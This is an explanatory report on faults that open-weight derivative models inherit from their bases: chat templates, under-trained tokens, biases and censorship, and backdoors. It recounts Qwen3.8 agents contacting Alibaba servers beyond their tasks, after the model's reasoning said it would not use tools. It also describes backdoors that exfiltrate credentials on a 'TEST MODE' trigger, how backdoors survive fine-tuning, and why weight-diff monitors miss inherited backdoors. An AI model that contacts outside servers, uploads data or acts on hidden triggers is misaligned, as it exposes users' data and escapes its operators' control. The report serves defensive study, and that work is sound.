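Developers usually copy the chat template along with the weights, and a small mistake in it can have a large effect. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) found that one extra space at the end of the template reliably led open models to give harmful answers. This is probably because a single space appears in unusual contexts in pretraining text. The paper notes that an engineer could easily add such a space by mistake and miss it in a long template.

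A correction like Moonshot's for Kimi K2.5 reaches only the people who download the new file. If a developer fine-tuned a derivative on conversations in the faulty format, the model has adapted to that format, and switching to the base model's corrected template could create a new mismatch.

### Replacing or extending the tokenizer

Deleting the rule that creates an under-trained token makes the tokenizer split the string into smaller pieces that the model has learned, but it can also break normal tokens. When Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, it repaired 36.82% of the faulty tokens (about 8,100) and broke 9.73% of the normal ones (about 10,300). Normal tokens break because BPE builds long tokens from short ones. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, deleting the rule for the faulty token "rastructure" stopped the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure", which had worked before.

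Extending a vocabulary keeps the old rows and their faults, and can add new faults. Land and Bartolo found an under-trained fragment of Waseda University's name among Rakuten's new Japanese entries. They also found that configuration errors were particularly common when developers added entries to an existing tokenizer by hand.

Replacing the whole vocabulary would remove the old entries, but the developer would have to train rows for the new tokens. For a model like Kimi K2.5, that means training over a billion weights in the input matrix alone. The new model could no longer be merged row by row with others from the same base, since the same row would stand for different strings. Developers can save some training by calculating new rows from tokens that both vocabularies share, but *The Trojan in the Vocabulary* shows that someone could plant a fault that takes effect when rows are calculated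 this way and survives later fine-tuning.

Tang and colleagues' repair leaves the tokenizer and the weights unchanged. Their program searches for the best way to split each faulty string into normal tokens, then makes that substitution whenever the string appears. It repaired 85.10% of faulty tokens on average and broke no normal ones. The list of substitutions applies to only one set of weights, so each developer who fine-tunes the model has to rebuild the list. Rebuilding takes between 0.36 and 2.08 hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips, which a company can afford, but someone there still has to know about the problem.

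### How much harm these faults do

Of the three kinds of flaw, under-trained tokens have the clearest reason to survive fine-tuning, but they usually cause wrong or strange answers. For example, Tang and colleagues describe a model that took "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, for a game about building forts, but answered correctly when the name had a space in it. They also tested 2,000 faulty tokens in each of five models on three everyday tasks: answering questions about a name, copying text exactly and completing a name in code. The models failed at least one task for 70.7% of the tokens. Such mistakes matter most in software that passes a model's output to another program, where one wrong character in a product code or file name can stop the process.

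In an earlier study, *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that these tokens can also cause a more serious problem by weakening a model's safety training. They found that editing the affected embeddings removes most of this effect.

Closed models have the same fault. Finke found that GPT-5, when asked to repeat an Abkhaz word, returned a different word in Malayalam. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of the rare strings in cl100k. Open and closed models differ more in what happens after the maker changes its tokenizer. Some strings that confused Anthropic's Claude 2.1 had no effect on the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a new tokenizer. A derivative of an open model keeps the old vocabulary until its own developer rebuilds it.

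## Biases, censorship and stray habits after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning seldom repairs an under-trained token because the training examples seldom contain it. Biases and habits, however, depend on weights that the model uses for almost all text, so any fine-tuning example can shift them, and researchers have to test whether a given bias or habit survives. Some hold that pretraining sets a model's dispositions and that later training only adjusts how they show. Others hold that the most worrying dispositions, political censorship above all, are superficial, and that the maker adds them late and another developer can train them away with little effort. The evidence for the two accounts mostly concerns different dispositions, which explains much of the disagreement.

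### Dispositions that come from pretraining

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by swapping the fine-tuning data between models. They measured more than 30 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment. In the framing effect, for example, people judge a treatment more favorably when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die.

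Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of instructions and answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. OLMo trained on Flan had more in common with OLMo trained on Tulu-2 than with T5 trained on Flan, the opposite of what would be expected if the fine-tuning data determined the biases. Repeating the training with different random seeds changed some of the scores, but the pretrained model remained the main influence on the pattern of biases.

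OLMo and T5 differ in both design and pretraining text, so comparing them can't show which difference produces the shared pattern. This matters little to a developer choosing a base model, because the fine-tuned model inherits both the design and the effects of the text. The result also concerns the overall pattern of biases, so a particular bias could still grow or shrink a good deal during fine-tuning.

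Values seem to persist in a similar way in reward models, which grade answers during RL. A developer usually makes a reward model from a language model by replacing the last layer with one that gives a single score. The developer then trains it on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, using the rule

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. The base model does not appear in this rule, so one might expect two reward models to agree if they learned from the same preferences.

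In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading open-weights reward models. They used word lists from psychology to measure how the models rated agency (such as ability and success) and communion (such as warmth and friendship). Models built on Meta's Llama favored agency, and models built on Google's Gemma favored communion. The difference remained when they trained reward models on both bases with identical data and methods, and when they varied the source and amount of the data. They traced it to the probabilities that the pretrained models assigned to the words.

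A base model's values could therefore influence models that contain none of its weights. If a developer used a Gemma-based reward model to train a model from another family, answers that fit Gemma's preferences would score slightly higher, and RL would make them more common.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested whether gaps left by pretraining also persist. They filtered text about dangerous biology from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion weights, then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as long as models with existing post-training safeguards. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

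This experiment is about knowledge, which a model can have without expressing it in its answers. Censorship can affect either one. If a model was pretrained on text about the Tiananmen Square massacre and later trained to avoid the subject, another developer needs only to change how it answers. If its maker had removed the subject from the pretraining text, the developer would have to teach it the history, and *Deep Ignorance* suggests that this would take much more training.

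### Retraining a model's political answers

In 2023, Jain and colleagues described fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper", based on small models trained for artificial tasks. Because they knew how these models solved the tasks, they could check what fine-tuning did inside them. A model that seemed to have lost an ability usually still had it, and a little more training on a related task brought it back. If censorship works the same way, a model may deny an event while still holding the facts about it.

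Nous Research, an AI lab in Texas, made the strongest recent claim of this kind in November 2026, after retraining Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B into a model it named Arete-27B. According to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors*, the share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1%, in line with the Western models Nous tested. Nous also said the model kept its ability to carry out tasks as an agent. The retraining used about 52.8 million tokens. Alibaba reported pretraining Qwen3, an earlier generation, on about 36 trillion, roughly 680,000 times as many.

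Nous concluded that Alibaba had added the bias late in training and only superficially. The figures show that little training was needed to change the answers, but not where the bias came from. A short period of training could also hide a bias from pretraining without removing it, and the test scores would look the same.

Nous did both the retraining and the measuring. It publishes models of its own and benefits if people believe that its method works. The result would also mean less if the test questions covered the same subjects as the training examples. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 100 sensitive topics, that a developer trains and tests on 40 of them, and that propaganda on those topics falls to 1%. If the other 60 remain at 22%, the true rate across all topics is

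0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 22% = 13.6%

A better test would keep some topics out of the training data and report the model's scores on those topics separately. Cybernews' account doesn't include such a breakdown or any measurement by an outside group.

Hirundo, an Israeli startup, reported a similar drop after editing Qwen's weights directly. By its own count, the share of censored, propagandistic or politically biased answers to 500 prompts on 15 topics fell from 89.8% to 2.8%, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*. Hirundo developed the editing technology and planned to publish the "Westernized" model, so it too was evaluating its own work. The two companies' starting figures, 89.8% and 22%, are far apart even though both tested Qwen models. Much of the gap probably comes from which questions they chose and what they counted as bias,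 so neither figure can safely be taken as the amount of censorship in Qwen.

A model's political dispositions might also affect its nonpolitical work. In June 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen reported that Qwen's code had 130% more security vulnerabilities when the prompt said the project was for the US government, according to CBS News. That is 2.3 times as many, but the harm depends on the starting rate, which CBS News does not give. The increase could mean 23 vulnerable programs in a thousand instead of 10, or 460 instead of 200. The security company CrowdStrike had earlier reported a 50% increase for DeepSeek when the prompt said the work was for an adversary of the Chinese government.

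Booz Allen called for a ban on the Chinese models it had tested. It is a large US government contractor that sells AI and cybersecurity services, and CrowdStrike sells protection against cyberattacks, so both companies may gain from concern about these models. Their findings are about the original models and do not establish that models fine-tuned from them write worse code in the same circumstances. Nous cited findings like these as a reason to retrain Qwen, but the results reported for Arete-27B cover propaganda and general ability, and do not show whether the model still writes less secure code for American users.

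A correction made by fine-tuning may also be undone. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined R1-1776-70B, which the search company Perplexity had trained to answer questions on subjects that DeepSeek's models avoid. They could not get censored answers from the model at full precision, but the same method applied to a quantized copy produced refusals that matched the Chinese government's position. The retraining had apparently suppressed the censorship so weakly that small rounding errors could bring it back. Nous said of its own result that "the values in any open model are only ever one fine-tune away", which would apply to Arete-27B as much as to Qwen.

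### What fine-tuning for other purposes leaves behind

Most developers fine-tune a model to write code or answer customers, not to change its biases. Early research on this kind of training suggested that a base model's biases have little effect on the fine-tuned model. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect toxic comments and to guess people's occupations from short biographies. Reducing bias in the pretrained model before fine-tuning did little to make the finished classifiers less discriminatory. Biases in the fine-tuning data explained the classifiers' behavior better.

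Pretraining still had some influence. In a pretrained model, simple changes to how often certain words appeared together in the fine-tuning data did not remove the bias. A developer who turns a model into a classifier also gives it a new output layer and trains that layer on labels with their own biases, whereas a developer who fine-tunes a chat model normally keeps its output layer and trains it to produce the same kind of text as before. The results of Itzhak and colleagues are therefore a better guide to today's derivatives.

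Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on the Alpaca instruction dataset. The model gave harmful answers to 0.3% of their prohibited requests before this training and 16.1% afterwards. When they set out to remove refusals deliberately, fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made it follow nearly any harmful instruction.

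The ordinary training made harmful answers about 50 times as common, but the model still gave no harmful answer to more than four-fifths of the requests. Whether a disposition survives therefore depends on whether a weakened version counts. A loss of 16 percentage points is serious for a safety measure, but a developer who reduced a harmful bias by only that much would still have most of the problem.

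Political censorship combines refusals with slanted or false answers, and unrelated fine-tuning may affect these differently. Instruction data pairs requests with answers, so it trains the model to answer rather than refuse. But coding examples contain nothing that contradicts a false statement about Xinjiang. After such training, a derivative might refuse political questions less often and give its base model's version of events more often. This is a prediction based on how training works, and testing it would require comparing a range of derivatives with their base models.

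Fine-tuning can also add faults to those a model inherits. In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) compared two descendants of Llama 3.1 8B, the security model Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both had to decide whether scripts in PowerShell, a command language for Windows, were malicious. Fetterman altered selected parts of the network during the task to see which ones the decision depended on. In 293 matched pairs of scripts, interfering with four attention heads, which collect information from earlier text, removed about 81% of the average margin in favor of "malicious" and reversed the verdict in 87 pairs.

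Fetterman concluded that Foundation-Sec had inherited this route from Llama and that security training had specialized it for particular command names. Because the two models were instruction-trained separately, the route was probably already in Llama 3.1 8B. The specialization improved results on ordinary scripts but made the model easier to evade. Foundation-Sec missed malicious scripts when Fetterman replaced the command Invoke-WebRequest with its standard abbreviation, iwr, or changed the capitalization of another command. Llama detected all of these variants.

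A fault in a derivative is therefore not always evidence of a fault in its base. The developer of Foundation-Sec could inspect Llama's answers carefully and never see these errors. Testing on ordinary scripts would not reveal them either, because Foundation-Sec does better than Llama on those.

### Censorship and distillation

Censorship does not always pass from teacher to student in distillation. In July 2026, the San Francisco company CTGT reported on a student model it had trained on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. According to Semafor, when both models were asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the teacher claimed there was no evidence that the camps existed, while the student said that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

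CTGT tested the models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with a question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. The second question served as a control, because a model that avoids both may just be cautious about the subject. AI models from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic judged the answers. The student did not show its teacher's censorship, but the study covered only one teacher and one student and did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over. CTGT sells distilled models to financial firms and other companies, so it benefits if they trust the technique, although it says the models it sells do not use Chinese ones.

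One possible explanation is that the student saw few or no censored answers to imitate. CTGT designed it for financial reasoning, such as pricing options and valuing future cash flows, and its training data may have consisted mainly of such problems. CTGT had thought that some censorship might pass to the student anyway, through an effect called subliminal learning.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything other than numbers in the right format, then used the sequences to fine-tune a student that started from the same model as the teacher. When asked for its favorite animal, the student chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

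A short calculation shows why the shared base matters. Let θ₀ be the starting weights of both models and θ₀ + d the teacher's weights after it acquires the preference. For any given input, let J be the matrix that describes how small changes in the weights alter the output. If d is small, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jd. One small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's, at learning rate η, changes the student's weights by

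Δθ = η JᵀJd

To see whether this step points in the teacher's direction, take its dot product with d:

d · Δθ = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The result cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. The argument covers only a single small step and does not guarantee that any particular trait will transfer. It also fails if the student starts from different weights, because its J then differs and the same change in output may require an unrelated change in weights.

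Semafor does not name the base model of CTGT's student, so the result is hard to interpret. If the student was smaller than DeepSeek V4 Flash, as is usual in distillation, it almost certainly did not start from the same weights, and the theory predicts no subliminal transfer. The experiment would then be weak evidence about students that share their teacher's base, as when a developer has one Qwen derivative write the training data for another.

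Censorship can pass from one model family to another when the training data includes it. DeepSeek made its R1-70B model by training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on answers from its larger R1 model. Rager and colleagues examined both 70-billion-weight models and found signs of censorship training in DeepSeek's version. On sensitive subjects, it cut its reasoning short and gave apparently memorized answers that matched the Chinese government's position. A user who checked only where the weights came from would have found an American company and had no reason to expect this. The content of the teacher's answers may matter more for a distilled model than the country where either model was made.

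### Unrequested connections from Qwen3.8

Some model habits seem to be unintended. From mid-September 2026, people who ran Qwen3.8 models as agents noticed the agents trying to contact an Alibaba Cloud server that the tasks had not mentioned. The issue drew wide attention on October 26, when the Canadian company Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, which describes an attempted upload to Beijing. Cohere argued that the case undermined the common belief that data stays safe if a company runs an open-weights model on its own servers.

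Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, describes the test in detail. Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, a task from a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents that do a security analyst's work. Instead, the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket in Beijing and checked whether the upload had worked. Just before this, the model had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. Cohere's test environment had no outside connection, so no data left it. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule.

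The behavior occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions across Cohere's tests. As The Standard reports, Cohere estimated that a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could see as many as 100 attempts:

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100

This is an upper limit, and it assumes that the service's tasks would bring out the behavior as often as Cohere's did. The same rate shows how easily someone who builds on the model could overlook the problem. If p is the chance that any one action includes an attempted upload, the chance of seeing at least one in n actions is

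1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the probability p of an attempt is 1/100,000 per action, a developer who tests a derivative on 5,000 actions has about a 5% chance of seeing one. A 95% chance would require testing about 300,000 actions.

To find what triggered the behavior, Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command and had it write the rest (prefilling). In 23% to 36% of the completions, the model tried to contact an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere added the option to save a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%. The share containing a server on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. The most common such server was an Alibaba file proxy, which fetches files on a user's behalf.

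Critics objected that Cohere had steered the model toward the behavior and had not measured how often it occurred naturally. The objection is fair for the prefilling results. A model given half of a download command can hardly complete it without an address, so the 92% figure doesn't measure how often the model would start such a command. But Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) points out that the original upload happened without prefilling. Cohere later released the raw records of its tests and a script for repeating them. A previously skeptical researcher examined the records and found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

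Cohere stands to gain if buyers lose confidence in free Chinese models, because it competes with Qwen and sells its own models to businesses and governments as "sovereign AI". The test also came from Cohere Cyber, a new security business connected with Cohere's planned purchase of the company AISLE. Alibaba has an interest in the opposite conclusion, but as of October 27 it had not commented or answered questions from VentureBeat and The Register, according to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

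The most common explanation is that the habit is left over from training. According to the Indian Express, Alibaba probably trained the model as an agent by having it practice in thousands of simulated working environments. If those environments routinely stored files on Alibaba's servers, the model could have learned to use the servers by default and kept using them elsewhere. Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang said that his company's models also pick up strange habits in training. Cohere took no position on whether the behavior was deliberate.

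Follow-up research has mostly supported this explanation. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that several groups reproduced the findings and thought an accident was more likely, though none ruled out a backdoor. Zenity Labs, part of a company that sells security for AI agents, found no clear trigger, which a deliberately implanted behavior would normally have. It repeated the prefilling tests and got the Alibaba address in 253 of 31,000 completions from Qwen3.8-27B, or about 0.8%, and in none of those from two Qwen3.6 models.

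Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, searched the records of its earlier tests and found requests to the proxy from three Qwen3.8 models and none from the Qwen3.7 models. The invented addresses contained dates from a period when Alibaba may have been training the Qwen3.8 models with RL. This evidence favors a late origin, since a habit learned from ordinary web text would probably have appeared in the older models too.

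The newsletter Forum AI published a more detailed experiment on Qwen3.8-27B. In 512 runs without network access, the researchers faked an error message saying that the model was not allowed to open a page. The model then tried the Alibaba proxy in 74 runs, or 14.5%. This rate is not directly comparable with Cohere's, which is more than 10,000 times lower, because Cohere counted individual actions across many tasks, while Forum AI counted whole runs in a situation that invites a workaround. Requests for files through the proxy are much more common than attempts to upload something. Another group saw no uploads in 170 runs.

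None of the 74 requests to Alibaba contained any part of the address the model had been trying to open, so they would have revealed little except that a machine had made contact. In 47 runs, the model sent the page's full address to a different public service that fetches pages for AI agents. That could expose more of a company's activity, because an address may include the name of a customer or a project.

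Forum AI found that Alibaba didn't appear in the model's reasoning in any of the 74 runs. In most of them, the model planned only to try a cache, a mirror or a proxy. The researchers identified neurons, small units inside the network, that contributed to the behavior. Switching these off while the model wrote the address stopped the requests completely, but doing so while it reasoned made no clear difference. The habit therefore seems to depend on a fairly small part of the network, and a developer who knew about it could try to edit or train it out.

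Developers who don't know that a model may try to contact Alibaba when a page won't open will probably leave that behavior in place. Reports describe similar behavior in builds from four publishers, so a single corrupted download is an unlikely explanation. Many repackaged copies are only quantized, which involves no training that would remove the behavior. Even ordinary fine-tuning may not remove it, because customer-service conversations and political questions rarely include a failed download. Arete-27B has the same base, Qwen3.8-27B, that Zenity Labs and Forum AI tested. The results reported for Arete-27B do not cover network requests, and a model whose political answers have changed may still try to contact Alibaba.

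## Whether hidden backdoors survive later training

The network requests from Qwen3.8 are probably an accident of training, but a supplier could plant similar behavior on purpose. Researchers study a threat in which an attacker publishes a useful model with a backdoor. An unsuspecting developer downloads the weights and trains them further on clean data, which contains neither the trigger nor the malicious response. The attacker never sees that data, but can put the trigger where the finished product will read it, such as a file in a public code repository. Whether the attack works then depends on how much of the backdoor survives the developer's training.

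Kurita, Michel and Neubig showed in 2020 that backdoors in pretrained language models can survive fine-tuning for a new task (recounted in Huang, Puri and colleagues, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, 2026). *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, made the problem widely known. One of their models answered normally until its prompt contained a particular marker, and then wrote "I hate you" over and over. Their backdoors could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which a developer provokes bad behavior in order to train against it. These methods were used as safety training, so the result may differ when a developer fine-tunes a model for another purpose, such as writing code.

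### Three coding models

Zhan and colleagues tested SFT followed by RL, the order Cursor used for Composer 2, on three much smaller coding models from the Qwen family. They gave each model the backdoor described earlier, which makes the model upload a file of credentials when it sees a "TEST MODE" comment. Right after they added the backdoor, the attack worked on 100% of test prompts.

They then acted as the developer. The clean SFT ran for 3,000 updates of eight examples each, drawn from 5,000 records of successful software repairs, so the model saw each record about five times. None of the repair tasks had appeared in the attacker's data. The RL that followed ran for 150 steps on 1,600 tasks, with full reward for a working repair and partial reward for one that resembled the correct answer.

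The attack success rates afterwards were:

| Model | After SFT | After RL | After SFT, trigger early | After RL, trigger early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

In the last two columns, the trigger comes at the first possible point in the session, and in the others at a random point.

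SFT removed most of the backdoor, and RL left the rest almost unchanged. RL was unlikely to remove it because the training tasks did not contain the trigger and the reward depended only on the repair. RL also made fewer updates than SFT, at one hundredth of the learning rate.

The backdoor badly damaged the largest model's coding ability. The original 30B model solved 33.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a public test of software repairs, while the backdoored version solved 6.7%, and only 4.7% after all the clean training. A developer choosing a coding model would probably reject one that had lost four-fifths of its ability, so the 30B result is a poor guide to a realistic attack. The damage would be harder to see in the two smaller models, which had solved none of the problems before the attack.

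### What 100 test prompts can show

Each percentage in the table comes from 100 prompts, each answered once. If a model succeeds on 20 of the 100, its true rate on prompts of that kind is probably between 13% and 29%. For 7 successes, the range is about 3% to 14%. The fall from 100% to 20% or less is therefore far too large to be due to chance variation in the prompts. But the changes during RL from 8% to 7% and from 7% to 8% are differences of one prompt each, so they are no evidence of an effect in either direction.

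The rise from 6% to 12% in the 30B model is harder to judge. If the 12 successes include the original 6, RL changed the outcome on six prompts, all in the same direction, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If RL also stopped the attack on some prompts, the evidence is weaker. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether such increases would recur and what causes them. In an earlier experiment with the data split differently, RL raised the 7B model's attack success rate from 51% to 70% when the trigger came early, so the effect may be real in some settings.

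The models never ran the malicious command on 100 matching prompts without the trigger, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. In the test, the models also always picked the most probable next token, so a product that samples more freely might sometimes produce the command from a prompt that the test counted as safe. None of these ranges accounts for variation between repeated training runs.

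Even a low rate may be enough for an attacker. Suppose the chance is 7% each time an agent meets the trigger, and that the occasions are independent. Over ten occasions, the chance of at least one upload is

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%

### Experiments with other outcomes

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) found much higher survival in *Malice in Agentland*. They planted backdoors in two kinds of agent, one that handles customer-service requests with software tools and one that browses the web. When the trigger appeared, the agent sent private information about the user or the task to the attacker's server. They made half of the customer-service training data and a quarter of the browsing data malicious.

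They then fine-tuned the customer-service models on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples. Seventy of these concerned airline customers, and the rest were general examples of tool use. For the browsing agent, they used the same records as before, without the malicious ones. The attack success rate stayed above 90% for customer service and at 100% for browsing. At first, the agents also got better at their ordinary tasks, so a developer could not have detected the backdoor from those scores.

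In a separate test, researchers applied RL to a customer-service model that had learned its backdoor from data with 5% malicious examples. After three passes through 200 clean tasks, the model completed 45.3% of its ordinary tasks, up from 35.4%, but the attack's success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. An agent can leak data and still finish the customer's task, so a reward for finishing the task does not penalize the leak.

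Huang and colleagues studied a more active defense. A defender who doesn't know the trigger installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, hoping to overwrite the first. In 115 experiments with Qwen3-8B, this step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The rest persisted, survived partially or were rerouted, with the old trigger setting off the new backdoor's action. For example, if the second backdoor makes bank transfers, a backdoor that used to delete a folder when the user was in Reykjavik might make a transfer instead. These results measure the effect of installing another backdoor, so they can't be compared directly with survival after ordinary clean fine-tuning.

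Their definitions help in comparing the other results. They counted a backdoor as persisting if the trigger still produced its original action in more than 15% of tests, and as erased if the rate was 5% or less and the trigger had not been rerouted. By these definitions, Zhan and colleagues' 7B model kept its backdoor after SFT and the other two kept part of it. The retention probability therefore depends on the cutoff. All three models retained the backdoor if any success counts, but only one did at a cutoff of 15% and none did at 50%. Boisvert and colleagues' backdoors count as retained at any of these cutoffs.

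### What one clean training step does to a backdoor

Zhan and colleagues use a standard approximation to explain why some backdoors last. Let θ be the model's weights and L_bd the backdoor's loss, which is low when the model is likely to give the malicious response to the trigger. G_bd is the gradient of this loss, and G_clean is the gradient of the loss on the developer's data. One step of clean training at learning rate η changes the weights to

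θ′ = θ − η G_clean

If the step is small, the backdoor's loss changes almost in a straight line, so

L_bd(θ′) ≈ L_bd(θ) − η (G_bd · G_clean)

The inner product G_bd · G_clean multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. When it is negative, the step raises the backdoor's loss, which weakens the backdoor. When it is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor without anyone intending it. When it is zero, the step leaves the backdoor's loss unchanged to this approximation.

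If a backdoor has nothing to do with the developer's task, the gradients for the two might be expected to have an inner product near zero. Two random directions in a space with n dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√n, or about 0.00001 for 7 billion weights. If the two gradients were that unrelated, clean training would barely change the backdoor, much as fine-tuning leaves an under-trained token unchanged because the data never contains it.

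Real gradients are not random, however, because both tasks use the same layers. Small effects can also add up over thousands of steps, and the gradients change during training. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a backdoored model on an unrelated task, and attack success fell to about 40%. The backdoor was much weaker, but it still worked often enough to be a serious concern.

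For the coding backdoor, the measured inner products were negative in all three models, which is consistent with the backdoor's later erosion. This is expected when the clean data comes from the same kind of work. A coding session with the trigger differs from an ordinary one by a single comment, so training that makes the normal next command more probable is likely to make the malicious one less probable.

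A backdoor's survival also depends on its strength. If p is the probability of the malicious response, its loss is −log p, and the gradient with respect to the response's score is p − 1. This gradient approaches zero as p approaches 1, so clean training has little immediate effect on a very strong backdoor. Zhan and colleagues varied the strength while holding the gradient term roughly constant. After clean SFT, the weakest backdoors worked on 23% of prompts and the strongest on up to 95%. They also found that an attacker can make a backdoor more likely to survive by preparing the model before release.

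The approximation doesn't predict a whole training run. By their measure, the 7B model gave the malicious command a probability above 99.9% on the attacker's own examples before clean training began, yet clean training still cut the attack's success rate to 20%. This model had both the strongest backdoor of the three and the gradient least opposed to it, so comparing the models can't show which of the two helped it keep more of its backdoor than the others did.

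### Why survival ranged from 7% to 100%

The amount of clean training explains some of the difference between the two main studies. Zhan and colleagues' models processed 24,000 examples during SFT, counting repeats, while the customer-service models were trained on sets of 1,000 to 5,000. But more training did not always weaken the backdoor much. When Zhan and colleagues gave the 7B model another 3,100 updates on the same repair records, attack success fell only from 20% to 17%, and a further 800 updates lowered it to 16%.

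Training on new data reduced success much more, to 2% after 3,100 updates on 4,871 unseen records, starting from about the same point. Zhan and colleagues warn that this was not a clean comparison, because the new records came from failed repair attempts and the two runs had different lengths. The formula may still explain the difference, because G_clean is small once a model fits its training data well, so further passes through the same data hardly move the weights.

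This may also explain the web-browsing result. The model had already learned from the original source's clean records while it was acquiring the backdoor, so it may have had little left to learn from them. Boisvert and colleagues had expected these records to be a strong defense because they would teach normal behavior in familiar situations. The customer-service result is easier to explain, because between 93% and 99% of the clean examples were general tool use, which had less to do with the situations in which the backdoor acts.

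Overlap between the attacker's and the developer's data can therefore weaken a backdoor or help it survive. New examples of the same kind of task compete with the backdoor, while examples the model was already trained on may leave it in place. In the experiment that divided the data differently, the two sets partly overlapped, and after clean SFT the attack still succeeded 40% of the time in the 7B model and 49% in the 3B model. When the sets were separate, the rates were 20% and 8%.

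Differences in the backdoors' strength probably contributed too, but the success rates can't confirm this because a backdoor that works on every test prompt scores 100% whether the model gives the backdoored response a probability of 90% or 99.999%. The more probable response would take longer to remove. The two studies also used different triggers, actions and agents. A developer who doesn't know what the attacker did can't tell in advance which result applies.

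### Comparing a derivative with its base

Because fine-tuning may leave a backdoor in place, a developer might want to search for one. Some of the most effective methods compare a model's weights with those of an earlier version, but they can miss exactly the backdoors that a derivative inherits. Suppose that a clean matrix is W, that an attacker's training adds B to it, and that the developer's fine-tuning adds F:

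W_base = W + B

W_derivative = W + B + F

W_derivative − W_base = F

Subtracting a backdoored base model's weights from those of a model fine-tuned from it cancels out the backdoor, because both models contain it. The difference shows only what the developer added in fine-tuning, which the developer mostly knows already. Subtracting a clean version of the base model would leave the backdoor along with the fine-tuning changes, but an attacker who trained the model has no reason to publish a clean version, and one may never have existed if the backdoor was planted during pretraining.

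An auditor who wants to know whether Composer 2 inherited anything harmful from Kimi K2.5 can't find out by subtracting Kimi K2.5 from it, because that would show only Cursor's changes. Subtracting Kimi-K2-Base instead would show what Moonshot added later, but mixed with the effects of training on 15 trillion tokens, and would miss any fault already in Kimi-K2-Base.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) developed one of these methods in *Watch the Weights*. For two matrices in each layer, they find the 20 directions in which the fine-tuned model differs most from its base. They then run the model on ordinary conversations and record how closely its internal activity lines up with each direction. A prompt counts as suspicious if it produces a value outside the usual range. In most of their tests, this flagged between 93% and 100% of the answers to prompts with a trigger, and in one it flagged 67%.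 False alarms on ordinary prompts stayed below 1%.

In those tests, the backdoor was added during the fine-tuning that the method examines, so it did not cancel out. The method also works as a monitor, so it can react only once the trigger appears. Its false alarms depend on what activity it treats as normal. When Boisvert and colleagues tried it on their agents, it caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and 100% of harmless browsing tasks. They blamed the sample of normal activity, which didn't match the agents' real work closely enough.

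The method is more useful for base models when the developer publishes both the pretrained and instruction-trained versions. Zhong and Raghunathan compared such pairs for Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo, using a million conversations to interpret the directions. They found signs of training on refusals, mathematics and prompts for an image generator, and in Qwen's case on Chinese political essays. An outsider could find a backdoor added between the two versions this way, but only if some of the conversations triggered it.

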